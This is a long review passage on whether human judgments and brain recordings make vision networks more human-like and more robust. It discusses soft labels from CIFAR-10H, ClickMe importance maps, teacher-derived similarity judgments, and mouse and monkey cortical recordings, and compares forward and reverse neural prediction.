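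This is good evidence that feedback can help without dropout. The two results may differ because the predictive-coding networks learned their feedback weights by reconstructing activity, while Greco and colleagues trained theirs only to name the image. Feedback connections constrain a network only to the extent that training uses them. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* reports a similar result in networks that combine sight and sound, where feedback changed which solutions training was likely to find.

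Feedback also can't fully explain why people are robust. In the 2018 experiments, people were much more robust than the networks even though a mask limited people's use of feedback. Feedback might be more important while a person is learning to see than during a brief glance.

### Faulty networks or faulty training?

Brain-like parts have brought modest gains, but it is still unclear whether today's networks are basically the right kind of system. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that networks often match human accuracy by using very different features and strategies from those people use. They called on scientists to reconsider what deep networks can reveal about human vision, and perhaps to stop using them as models of it.

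In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers compare how people and networks label strange images that networks confidently assign to a class, although most people see no familiar object in them. An earlier study had reported that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But in its 48-label version, participants counted as agreeing if they matched the network on just two of 48 images. On average, they chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing.

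Dujmović and colleagues then ran a test with four options per image. When the other options were random, participants picked the network's answer 49.8% of the time. When the other options also suited the image's visible features, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. For example, one image that a network had classified as a volcano contained a bright orange curve, so the other options included "lighter" and "table lamp". Participants in the first condition had apparently been making sensible guesses from colours and simple shapes.

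In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agree that networks use different strategies from people, and think the problem is getting worse. They had people mark the most informative parts of about a quarter of ImageNet's images. People mostly marked the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars, whereas a vision transformer used background grass to recognise a hare. Among recent networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy matched the human markings less closely.

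The two sides disagree about the cause. According to Linsley and Serre, Bowers and colleagues blame the architecture. Linsley and Serre accept that brain-inspired mechanisms can improve networks, but they mainly blame the training data and objectives. Their best evidence is that existing architectures became much better aligned with people once training also used the human markings. They suggest that future networks could learn from realistic three-dimensional scenes, with objectives such as predicting what comes next. They also argue that no other kind of model can yet rival people on visual tasks. That is a practical reason to keep working on deep networks, but it isn't evidence that they can become human-like.

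Experiments on shape bias support Linsley and Serre because they show that a strong texture bias is not built into the architectures tested. Training ResNet-50 on restyled images gave it a shape bias without any change to its architecture. Lu and colleagues' developmental training schedule, published two years after the exchange, also raised shape bias in eight other architectures.

The agreement with human markings is weaker evidence, because it shows which parts of an image a network uses but not which features it uses within them. A network could rely on a hare's head, as people do, and still recognise the hare by its fur. The networks from Lu and colleagues also missed most of the hidden shapes in IllusionBench, so changing the data and its order has not removed every difference that Bowers and colleagues object to. Adversarial training changes the data and objective far more directly,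 but it still leaves networks much less robust to attacks than people. The architecture may be part of the reason, but none of the brain-inspired designs tested so far has closed that gap either.

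## Do richer labels and human judgments make networks more robust?

Linsley and Serre pointed out that existing architectures moved closer to people when training used human markings. Ordinary training uses only one class name per photograph. Researchers have tried adding other judgments, such as how people divide their answers between classes, which parts of an image they find informative and which objects they consider similar. Networks trained this way agree more with people and recognise somewhat more unfamiliar photographs. There is much less evidence that they are more robust to noise, blur or attacks.

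### What a class label leaves out

DT Next's *Vision gap*, an article for general readers, gives the example of a hairless Sphynx cat, which a network with more human-like vision might confuse with a tiger but probably not with an elephant. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, the usual loss is the same whether the other 0.4 goes to "tiger" or "elephant". The label also leaves out which part of the picture shows the cat, and that cats are more like dogs than like trucks.

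The alternatives differ in how much information a single answer can carry. A label that picks one of CIFAR-10's ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and one that picks from ImageNet's 1,000 classes carries at most about 10. When people choose the odd one out of three images, their choice carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. But 1,000 images form about 166 million triplets, so researchers can ask many such questions about the same images.

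A full distribution over classes can carry more information than a single label. If 50 people each assign an image to one of ten classes, there are about 12.6 billion possible tallies, so the tally could carry up to 33.5 bits. In practice it carries far less, because people agree about most photographs.

Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, instead counted comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z". They assumed that each class has a centre in the network's representation and that labels depend on an image's distance from these centres. With three classes, the ordinary or "hard" label "cat" implies two comparisons, because the image must be closer to the centre for cats than to those for dogs and trucks. A "soft" label of 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% truck adds a third, that the image is closer to dogs than to trucks. Labels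 also imply comparisons between images, such as which of two is closer to the centre for cats. For n images spread evenly over k classes, the totals are

hard labels: n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k)

soft labels: kn(k + n − 2)/2.

Soft labels should be especially valuable when there are many classes and few images of each. With ten images in ten classes, hard labels provide 180 of the 3,420 possible comparisons (about 5%) and soft labels provide 900 (about 26%). With 1,000 images in 1,000 classes, soft labels still provide about 25%, but hard labels provide only 0.05%. With 10,000 images in ten classes, even soft labels provide only about 0.1%.

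### Why more information may not help

The two-cue classifier shows how a label can carry more information without making a network more robust. Suppose its score, a·s + b·t, gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and 95% of people call an ordinary photograph of a cat a cat. Matching that percentage fixes a + b at about 3, whereas a hard label only pushes the sum upward. But the shape rule (a = 3, b = 0) and the texture rule (a = 0, b = 3) both match it, so more detailed labels can't determine which cue the network uses as long as the cues agree.

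Soft labels can help if the strength of the cues varies. Suppose a second cat is partly hidden, so its shape cue is only 0.5, but its fur is clear. If people go by shape, their score falls to 1.5 and about 82% answer "cat". A network that matches people on both images needs a + b = 3 and 0.5a + b = 1.5, so its weight on shape, a, is 3 and its weight on texture, b, is 0. Hard labels would be "cat" for both images, so they wouldn't exclude the texture rule.

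This works only because the uncertainty comes from people. Label smoothing, a common technique, takes the same share of probability from the correct class of every image and spreads it evenly over the others. If label smoothing gave both cats 95%, the equations would be a + b = 3 and 0.5a + b = 3, whose only solution is the texture rule. To show that human judgments help, an experiment therefore has to compare them with labels that are equally soft but contain no human information.

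### Fifty opinions per image

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Over 2,500 people each sorted 200 images into the ten classes, which gave about 51 judgments per image. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so people disagree about them more often than about sharp photographs.

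To train a network on these judgments, the researchers used the loss

L = −Σ p_human(c) · ln p_network(c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. If 70% of people answer "cat" and 30% "dog", the loss is lowest when the network gives the same percentages.

They trained eight convolutional architectures from scratch on 9,000 of the images at a time, with either human distributions or hard labels. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10's usual 50,000 training images and on photographs from other sources. In the most unfamiliar set, ibexes and gazelles were labeled as deer, and zebras as horses. With human distributions instead of hard labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on the CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the most unfamiliar set. It improved for every architecture and every test set.

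The gain from human labels grew in percentage points as the images became less familiar, as Peterson and colleagues emphasise, but the labels eliminated about 6% of the errors on CIFAR-10 and only 4% on the most unfamiliar set. The improvement is consistent but small, and it applies to new kinds of photograph rather than to noise or blur.

Before the attacks, they trained the networks on the 50,000 images with hard labels, and then on the other images with either hard or human labels. After a single-step attack, average accuracy was 20.8% with hard labels and 24.5% with human labels. Five of the eight architectures did better with human labels, two did worse and one did the same. But an attack with many steps reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with human labels.

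The loss rose more slowly during that attack in networks trained on human labels. Peterson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these networks are harder to attack, but an accuracy of 1% means that the attack succeeded. The slower rise could also just mean that the networks were less confident. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, and one that gives it 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, but both probably name the wrong class.

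### Human judgments or just softer labels?

Peterson and colleagues also compared human labels with other ways of softening labels. One was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Another gave every image in a class the same label, the average of all human answers for that class. Every cat image then had the same small probability of being a dog, however clear the picture was.

On a new set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10, a VGG network had a loss of 0.62 with hard labels, 0.56 with mixup, 0.51 with class averages and 0.49 with a separate human distribution for each image. Class averages therefore produced most of the improvement on new photographs. With PyramidNet, another architecture, class averages did slightly better than separate distributions. Separate distributions mattered more for predicting human answers, where VGG's loss was 0.34 with separate distributions and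 0.42 with class averages. The attack tests compared human labels only with hard labels, so the small gains in those tests might come simply from using soft labels, whether or not they reflect human judgments.

Sucholutsky and colleagues included the more direct control, label smoothing that roughly matched the softness of human labels. They used CIFAR-10H, people's slider ratings for all ten classes, and ratings of how typical each image was of its class. The table shows the loss (lower is better) of networks trained on few images.

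| Labels | 80 images per class | 8 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10H | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Smoothing matched to CIFAR-10H | 1.73 | 2.19 |
| Slider ratings | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Smoothing matched to slider ratings | 1.71 | 2.13 |
| Typicality ratings | 2.10 | 2.25 |

CIFAR-10H labels did better than other equally soft labels, so the human answers contributed something. The slider ratings had almost no advantage over label smoothing, and the typicality ratings did worse than hard labels, so human judgments evidently don't help in every form.

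More detailed labels also didn't always help. On the most unfamiliar photographs, the loss was 1.57 when the slider ratings covered two classes per image, 1.47 when they covered four and 1.60 when they covered all ten. Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that softer labels do worse partly because people make more errors when giving them.

These comparisons measure loss, which lower confidence can also reduce, and none of them tests networks on noise, blur or attacks. A better control for robustness would swap the human label distributions among images of the same class. The labels would remain as soft and keep the usual confusions between classes, but a clear photo of a cat might get the uncertain label of a blurry one. If networks trained on the swapped labels were as accurate under distortion and multi-step attacks as those trained on the original labels, the human judgments about individual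 images would have added nothing to robustness.

### Marking the parts that matter

People can also judge which parts of an image matter for recognising an object. In the online game *ClickMe*, a person selects the parts of a photograph that seem most important, and a network tries to name the object from those parts. The game produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet images. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) used these maps to compare 84 networks with people.

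They mapped which pixels mattered to a network by calculating how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They then correlated this map with the human one and divided the result by the correlation between maps from different groups of people, so a network that agreed with people as well as people agree with each other would score 100%. The best network scored 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at classifying photographs, scored 22%, about the same as a far less accurate BagNet. Only 42 of the networks did better than a single average human map, which mainly marks the centre of the picture.

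The researchers then added a penalty to training, which they call the neural harmonizer:

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ Σ θ².

g is the network's importance map, φ is the human one, θ stands for the weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. Pᵢ makes progressively smaller and blurrier copies of each map, so that the maps are compared in broad outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The last term is ordinary weight decay.

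Suppose an importance map covers only the face, body, grass and sky in a photograph of a hare. The values for these parts, in that order, are 8, 2, 1 and 1 in the human map and 1, 2, 8 and 1 in the network's. After rescaling, only the face is positive in the human map and only the grass in the network's, each with a value of about 1.7. The penalty at this scale is √(1.7² + 1.7²), or about 2.4. If the network's values were 80, 20, 10 and 10, the penalty would be zero, because it depends only on relative importance.

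Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on all of ImageNet, applying the penalty only to the images that had human maps. A vision transformer's agreement with humans rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly, while EfficientNet-B0 became much more aligned with humans but hardly more accurate. The transformer must have learned more than to attend to the centre, because the average human map scores below 38%.

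To test whether networks also use these parts as people do, the researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels against scrambled noise. They gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether each image showed an animal. As more pixels appeared, the harmonised transformer's accuracy improved in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's, although training had not required this.

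The main experiments didn't measure accuracy under noise, blur or attack. They also didn't show that the networks needed the correct map for each photograph. A suitable control would train a network with maps swapped between images. The swapped maps would still concentrate on the centre, as usual, but would often mark the wrong parts of the image.

### A closer match to visual cortex

For years, the better a network was at naming photographs, the better it predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this was no longer true. They compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys, who each viewed 14 images. The monkeys looked at different points in each image, so the recordings showed how strongly each of 95 neurons responded to different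 parts of it. The researchers predicted these responses from weighted sums of a network's units and tested the predictions on images left out of the fitting.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons' activity less well. Transformers, larger datasets, learning without labels and adversarial training didn't prevent this. In highly accurate networks, the units that best matched the neurons often responded to the background. Six networks trained with the harmonizer predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks on all three sets of recordings. Linsley and colleagues concluded that training routines and data were a much bigger obstacle to matching the neurons than architecture.

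The paper calls the problem "resolved" in one place and "partially fixed" in another, and the weaker claim seems safer. The neurons came from areas the researchers chose for their response to faces, and *ClickMe* players mostly mark the faces of animals. A network that learns to detect faces should therefore predict these neurons' responses better, even if the rest of its vision remains unlike a human's. The neurons also responded to other objects, so faces may not explain the whole improvement. A closer match to the cortex does not necessarily make a network more robust, and training networks directly on neural responses is a better way to test whether it does.

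### Similarity judgments from a teacher network

People can judge only a limited number of images, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used a network to expand a set of human judgments into a much larger one (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025).

1. They took the image-processing part of SigLIP, a large vision-language model, as the "teacher". They adjusted its representation x of each image to Wx + b, choosing W and b so that the teacher reproduced human odd-one-out choices on images of 1,854 objects. The training target also included how uncertain people were. A penalty kept the adjustment from scrambling the fine distinctions SigLIP had already learned.
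2. They ran ImageNet's training images through the adjusted teacher and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then formed triplets from two images in one cluster and one in another, and recorded the probability the teacher gave to each possible choice. This produced as many synthetic judgments as they wanted.
3. They trained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities. Another penalty kept the students' weights close to their original values.

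The probabilities come from similarities between representations. If the similarity is 2 between a cat and a dog but 0 between either animal and a truck, the probability that the truck is the odd one out is e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰), or about 79%. The teacher chose the same image as people in 61.7% of the original test triplets. No model could do much better than 66.7%, because people disagree with each other.

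Muttenthaler and colleagues then collected new judgments from 473 people. On triplets of broadly different objects, the original students agreed with the most common human choice 36% to 57% of the time. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time, more often than individual participants did (62%). One student had represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit with the same texture, colour or background, but after training it represented them as similar to other animals.

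The students also became more accurate on unfamiliar photographs. They improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, where the training and test images show different subgroups of each category. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe these gains as comparable to those of the best methods designed for robustness. ImageNet-A's photographs are called "natural adversarial examples", but they don't test adversarial robustness as defined here, because nobody altered them to fool a network.

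The human judgments may not be responsible for all of these gains. SigLIP is a powerful network, and students could learn useful features from it even without the adjustment to match people. The right control would be to train the same students on the same triplets using SigLIP's original similarities. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned network with an unaligned one on triplets where the two disagreed, and every participant agreed more with the aligned network. This is strong evidence that alignment made the network's similarities more like people's, but it doesn't establish that the human judgments made the network more robust.

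There is also no single correct set of similarities to teach. DT Next points out that a coffee mug belongs with other drinkware in a cupboard, but its size matters more to someone packing a box. Muttenthaler and colleagues list context, individual differences and cultural differences as limitations of their method.

### Which images should people judge?

Peterson and colleagues paid each participant $1.50, so the judgments for CIFAR-10H cost about $3,900, or 39 cents per image, before any fees. At that rate, labelling 1.2 million ImageNet photographs would cost nearly half a million dollars, and choosing among 1,000 classes would take people much longer than choosing among ten. Most of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H came from about 30% of the images, so researchers could save money by finding those first. But people disagree less about sharp photographs, so measuring their uncertainty could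 take even more judgments per image.

Synthetic judgments are much cheaper than human ones, but their quality depends on the teacher model. If the teacher rates two animals as similar because of their fur, its students may learn to do the same. Human judgments on 1,854 objects can correct such errors only if the errors appear among those objects and the correction generalizes to the rest of ImageNet.

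These projects mostly asked people about ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture usually agree. In the two-cue classifier, the label "cat" on a cat with elephant skin carries at most one bit, but it rules out the texture rule. Soft labels can't do that when the cues agree. Researchers might therefore gain more by asking people about silhouettes, noisy photographs and images altered by an attack than by collecting more detailed judgments about clear pictures.

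Soft labels would be particularly useful for attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that an attack sometimes leaves no clear object in the picture. Adversarial training normally keeps the original label for these images, which forces the network to give a confident answer where people are unsure. Using the distribution of human answers as the label would let the network be uncertain about these images while still requiring the right answer on images that people recognise easily.

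## Does training on brain recordings make networks more robust?

Human judgments don't show how the brain represented an image before the person answered. Recordings from the visual cortex partly do, so researchers can use them to constrain a network's inner layers directly. Networks trained to match recordings from mice and monkeys have become more robust to noise and several other distortions. But the mouse recordings gave much less protection against adversarial attacks than adversarial training does, and a target computed from pixels alone worked about as well as those recordings.

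### Similarities from the mouse cortex

Li and colleagues added a penalty based on mouse cortex recordings to a network's loss. They first showed greyscale ImageNet photographs to mice on a treadmill while recording about 8,000 V1 neurons at once. In each session, a mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times, for half a second each time. They used the repeats to measure how reliably each neuron responded, and gave less weight to neurons whose response to the same photograph varied a lot.

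The responses to photograph i form a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average response to all photographs and scaled the result to a length of one, which gives a list eᵢ. The neural similarity of two photographs is then

Sᵢⱼ = eᵢ · eⱼ,

which is 1 if both photographs shift the neurons' activity in the same way, 0 if the shifts are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Neural responses are noisy. Similarities between responses to different photographs, measured from single viewings, had a correlation of only 0.39 with similarities averaged over repeated viewings. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small three-layer network to predict each neuron's response from the photograph, the mouse's pupil and its running speed. Similarities between the predicted responses had a correlation of 0.73 with the averaged ones. They used the predictions for 5,000 photographs to calculate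 target similarities for about 12.5 million pairs of photographs.

The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 images with the loss

L = L_class + α · [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_neural)]².

L_class is the usual classification loss, S_network is the similarity of two photographs in the network's inner layers, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Arctanh stretches out similarities close to 1 or −1, so the same gap produces a larger penalty there. If the neural similarity is 0.8 and the network's is 0.5, the penalty before multiplying by α is 0.30. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0, the gap is the same but the penalty is 0.10.

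This network classified about 50% of the noisiest test images correctly, compared with about 20% for a network without the penalty. It lost little accuracy on clean images. Similarities from the raw recordings didn't produce the same improvement. Shuffled neural similarities and similarities from the layer of VGG-19 that best resembles V1 both helped, but less than the denoised neural similarities.

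To measure adversarial robustness, they searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 images that made the network misclassify it. The table shows the median size of these changes, measured by the largest shift in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 and on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Smallest successful change (0 to 1) | In levels (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 | 0.6 |
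| VGG-19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.7 |
| Shuffled neural similarities | 0.0030 | 0.8 |
| Neural similarities | 0.0034 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 | 7.4 |

The neural penalty made the network about a third harder to attack, but shuffled similarities produced more than half of that gain. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the best defence at the time was far ahead, at 0.029 against 0.0034 for the neural penalty. They added that this defence takes a lot of computation and does much worse when the attacker faces a different kind of limit, such as one on the number of altered pixels. Still, the attacker could fool the network trained with the neural penalty on half the images with changes of 0.9 levels or less, which are too small for anyone to see.

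### Pixels can replace the recordings

V1 neurons respond to simple local features such as stripes, so photographs with similar pixels should produce similar activity there. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid compared the neural similarities that Li and colleagues used as training targets with similarities computed from the photographs' pixels. The correlation was 0.83, so pixel similarity accounts for about 69% (0.83²) of the variance in the neural similarities.

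They then trained networks on the pixel similarities instead. These networks became more robust to random noise and to an attack that uses only the network's answers, but not to adversarial images computed for another network. Training on pixel similarities therefore gave only part of the benefit.

Attias and colleagues also tested a cruder target, in which they rounded every similarity above 0.8 up to almost 1, every similarity below −0.8 down to almost −1, and everything in between to 0. Networks trained with this target did about as well on all three tests as those trained with the neural target. Neither target helped against a fourth attack, which makes small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the right answer.

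The rounding may explain why this works. If a photograph's pixels have a standard deviation of 1 and someone adds independent noise with standard deviation σ, the similarity between the photograph and its noisy copy is about 1/√(1 + σ²), which is 0.8 when σ is 0.75. A network that learned the rule would therefore represent a photograph and any copy with weaker noise almost identically, even though it never trained on noisy copies. Consistent with this, the target helped most against corruptions that affect fine detail.

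The pixel control shows that a network can get the robustness measured in these tests without brain data. Brain data may still contain something else of value, because the recordings came from V1, the part of the cortex where responses should follow pixels most closely. The neural targets also came from a small network fitted to the recordings, which may have smoothed away information that pixels lack. A sharper test would be to remove the part of the neural similarities that pixel similarity predicts, train a network on the remainder and check whether it still becomes more robust.

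Training on V1 recordings is also unlikely to make a network favour shape over texture. Cat fur and elephant skin contain different stripes, so V1 neurons should respond differently to them even when the animal's outline is the same. Recordings that rule out classifying by texture would have to come from an area that responds mainly to the object.

### Recordings from monkeys

In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), Safarani, Nix and colleagues trained one network both to classify images and to predict neural responses. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two macaques, which saw about 24,000 greyscale ImageNet photographs for 120 milliseconds each. As Li and colleagues had done, they first trained a model to predict the neurons' responses. They then used it to generate responses to the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with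 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide.

A VGG-19 learned both tasks with the loss

L = L_class/σ_c² + L_neural/(2σ_n²) + ln σ_c + ln σ_n.

L_neural is the average squared error in predicting the responses. Training also sets σ_c and σ_n, which determine how much each task counts. The sum of the first term and ln σ_c is smallest when σ_c² = 2L_class, and the sum of the second term and ln σ_n is smallest when σ_n² = L_neural. Both weighted terms then equal 1/2, so neither task dominates the loss.

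The researchers tested the network on 14 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, none of which it had trained on. It was more robust than an ordinary VGG-19 on nine of them, mostly noise, blur and digital damage such as pixelation, but not on weather such as fog and snow. Shuffling the neural responses among the images removed the benefit. Across networks with different training settings, those that predicted neural responses better were also more robust, even after controlling for accuracy on clean images.

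Another of their experiments shows how much such training could achieve with a better target. They trained a network on corrupted images and recorded its responses to clean ones. A second network learned to predict these responses while training only on clean images, and it became nearly as robust as the first to most corruptions. A robust system's responses to ordinary photographs can therefore contain enough information to make another network robust to distortions absent from its training images.

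The network trained on monkey data often came close to this level too, but Safarani and colleagues describe their models as "still far behind" human vision. The shuffled control shows that the match between images and responses mattered, but it doesn't show that the responses had to come from a brain. Given the pixel result, the obvious comparison would be a network that predicts the output of simple fixed filters instead of neurons.

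Dapello, Kar and colleagues turned from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where neurons respond to whole objects. Their 2022 paper, *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, reported that aligning a network with macaque IT made its behaviour more like people's and improved its adversarial robustness. IT is a more promising source of constraints than V1, because recognising an object requires ignoring many differences between images of it, and pixel similarity alone can't show which ones.

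Even IT may not be robust enough for networks to copy. Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Neural Representations May Already Be as Robust as Corresponding Biological Neural Representations*, developed a method for disrupting the activity of primate neurons by altering images. The neurons were about as susceptible as existing adversarially trained networks. They may be even more susceptible, because a search for harmful image changes can miss the most harmful one.

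If individual neurons are this fragile, people's resistance to attack may come from how the brain combines their responses. Suppose a decision depends on the average response of 100 neurons that all respond equally. A change that doubles one neuron's response and leaves the others alone raises the average by only 1%. Decisions can therefore be robust even when individual neurons are fragile, although an attack aimed at the average could do more damage. A network trained to match neurons one at a time could reproduce their fragility without learning to combine their responses as the brain does.

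### Are brain-like networks more robust?

If resembling the brain makes networks robust, networks that resemble it more should resist attacks better, even without training on neural data. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with 118 networks from Brain-Score, a public library that scores networks on how well they match neural recordings and behaviour. The paper's January 2026 version covers 144 networks and 105 benchmarks. Hoak and colleagues attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and calculated how much of the variation in accuracy under attack each type of score could explain.

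| Largest change allowed (0 to 255) | Match to neural recordings | Match to behaviour | Accuracy on standard and altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 levels | 9.4% | 5.7% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 levels | 4.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 level | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

Even the 9.4% is of little practical use, because knowing a network's average neural score would reduce the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5% (√(1 − 0.094) ≈ 0.95). The relationship also weakened as the attacks grew stronger, and at one attack strength it was no longer statistically significant. All three attacks were much weaker than the changes of 8 levels common in tests on CIFAR-10.

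Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness more strongly than the averages did. Networks tended to be more robust if they matched V1 and V2 responses to textures, or if they named the shape in cue-conflict images. But the sample included adversarially trained networks, and adversarial training is known to raise shape bias, so it may explain the link between shape bias and robustness. If it does, giving a network a shape bias some other way wouldn't necessarily make it more robust.

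Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out all seven VOneNets, whose fixed filters are modelled on V1, because AutoAttack couldn't get usable gradients from them. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated these networks' robustness. This concern applies less to later tests that switched off the networks' internal noise.

Researchers have also asked the reverse question, whether robust networks are more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque IT and V4, the area before it. Adversarial training had substantially changed the networks' representations, making them much less similar to those of ordinary networks, but it had not made them more similar to those in the macaque cortex.

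Robust networks don't agree especially well with people either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the top-ranked robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,008 images. They agreed with human judgments 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. The highest agreement possible, given how consistent the human judgments were, was about 86% to 88%. The more robust networks did not agree with people more often.

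Other experiments do find a connection when they make small, targeted changes to images. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences in model-brain alignment*, researchers used networks to alter images along the features that best predicted IT neurons. A robust network strengthened outlines, such as the curves of a face, whereas a standard network mostly altered textures such as fur. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) likewise reports that robust networks respond to small changes more like the brain does.

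These findings don't necessarily conflict. Adversarial training controls how a network responds to small changes in each training image, and it may make those responses more like the brain's. It hardly constrains how the network relates very different images, such as whether it represents a lizard as closer to a snake or to a leaf.

### Why predicting neurons constrains so little

Most brain scores measure forward prediction. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, then predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's unit activations. A network can score highly on this test even if it relies on features the brain doesn't use.

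Suppose a network has ten units, two that follow an object's shape and eight that follow its texture, and every recorded neuron follows shape. A weighted sum of the units can predict every neuron perfectly by using only the two shape units. The texture units don't lower the network's score on this test, even though its classifications may depend entirely on them.

Li and colleagues chose to match similarities partly for this reason. Suppose a network has one shape unit and one texture unit, and its activity is (1, 1) for a cat with cat fur and (1, −1) for a cat with elephant skin. The similarity is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. If the recorded neurons respond identically to both pictures, their similarity is 1, so the penalty is large until the texture unit weakens. Forward prediction would impose no penalty. Safarani and colleagues' network learned by forward prediction, so in principle its training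 allowed more features that the monkeys didn't share.

Canatar and Feather (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, found that networks can predict the visual cortex about equally well while organising their activity in different ways. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* attacked networks' predictions of human brain scans. The networks differed far more in their resistance to these attacks (normalised variance 0.025) than in their accuracy (0.002). Adversarial training made the predictions more resistant but less accurate.

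Forward prediction is also close to its limit on some standard tests. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should compare a network's score with how well one animal's brain predicts another's. On a classic set of IT recordings, networks already reach about 90% of that level. Choosing the highest-scoring network on such a test can't do much to select for robustness, because even fragile networks score well.

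### Predicting the network from the brain

Muzellec and Kar (2025) reversed the test in *Reverse Predictivity*, measuring how well neurons in macaque IT predict the units of a network. For the network with ten units, shape neurons would predict the two shape units perfectly and the eight texture units not at all, so the average would be 20%. But this result requires images in which shape and texture vary independently. If they always varied together, the neurons would predict the texture units perfectly too.

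According to SciTechDaily, the study, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, used 1,320 natural or realistic images of objects such as bears, cars and chairs. Another 300 showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other altered forms. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units less well.

Muzellec and Kar's comparison between monkeys makes it less likely that the missing features are in IT neurons that nobody recorded. Although the recordings from each monkey covered only a tiny fraction of the neurons in IT, one monkey's neurons predicted another's about equally well in both directions. If a network's units were like another monkey's neurons, the recorded cells should have predicted them too.

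In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar found that the network units that neurons predicted well were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well people and macaques could tell objects apart. The poorly predicted units, with their features peculiar to networks, are a plausible cause of networks' fragility, but the behavioural result doesn't establish that. Researchers would have to suppress those units and check whether the network became more robust.

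Training can reduce the mismatch even without brain data. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR and controlled how it spread its activity over different patterns. If the patterns are ranked by how much of the variation in activity they explain, the i-th pattern's share is roughly proportional to i^(−α). The tenth pattern explains about a third as much as the first when α is 0.5, and a tenth as much when α is 1. The researchers penalized the network whenever α differed from a chosen target.

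Larger values of α concentrated the network's activity in fewer patterns and made it easier to predict from the brain. The share of variance that macaque neurons explained in the network's units rose from 12% to 29%. Kostousov and colleagues call the drop in forward prediction "modest", but their combined score of 31% implies that it fell to about 33%, well below where it started. Their results don't include accuracy under distortions or attacks, so they don't show whether the more predictable networks were also more robust.

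Reverse prediction also has a flaw, because a network can score well by discarding features. If the recorded neurons encode both shape and texture, they will perfectly predict the units of a network that encodes only texture, and that network will be as fragile as any other that ignores shape. Forward prediction would reveal the missing shape features, since texture units can't predict the shape neurons when shape and texture vary independently.

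Requiring good prediction in both directions is therefore a much tighter constraint than requiring either alone. But like any linear match between representations, it would still let a network represent texture more strongly than the brain does, and so rely on texture more.
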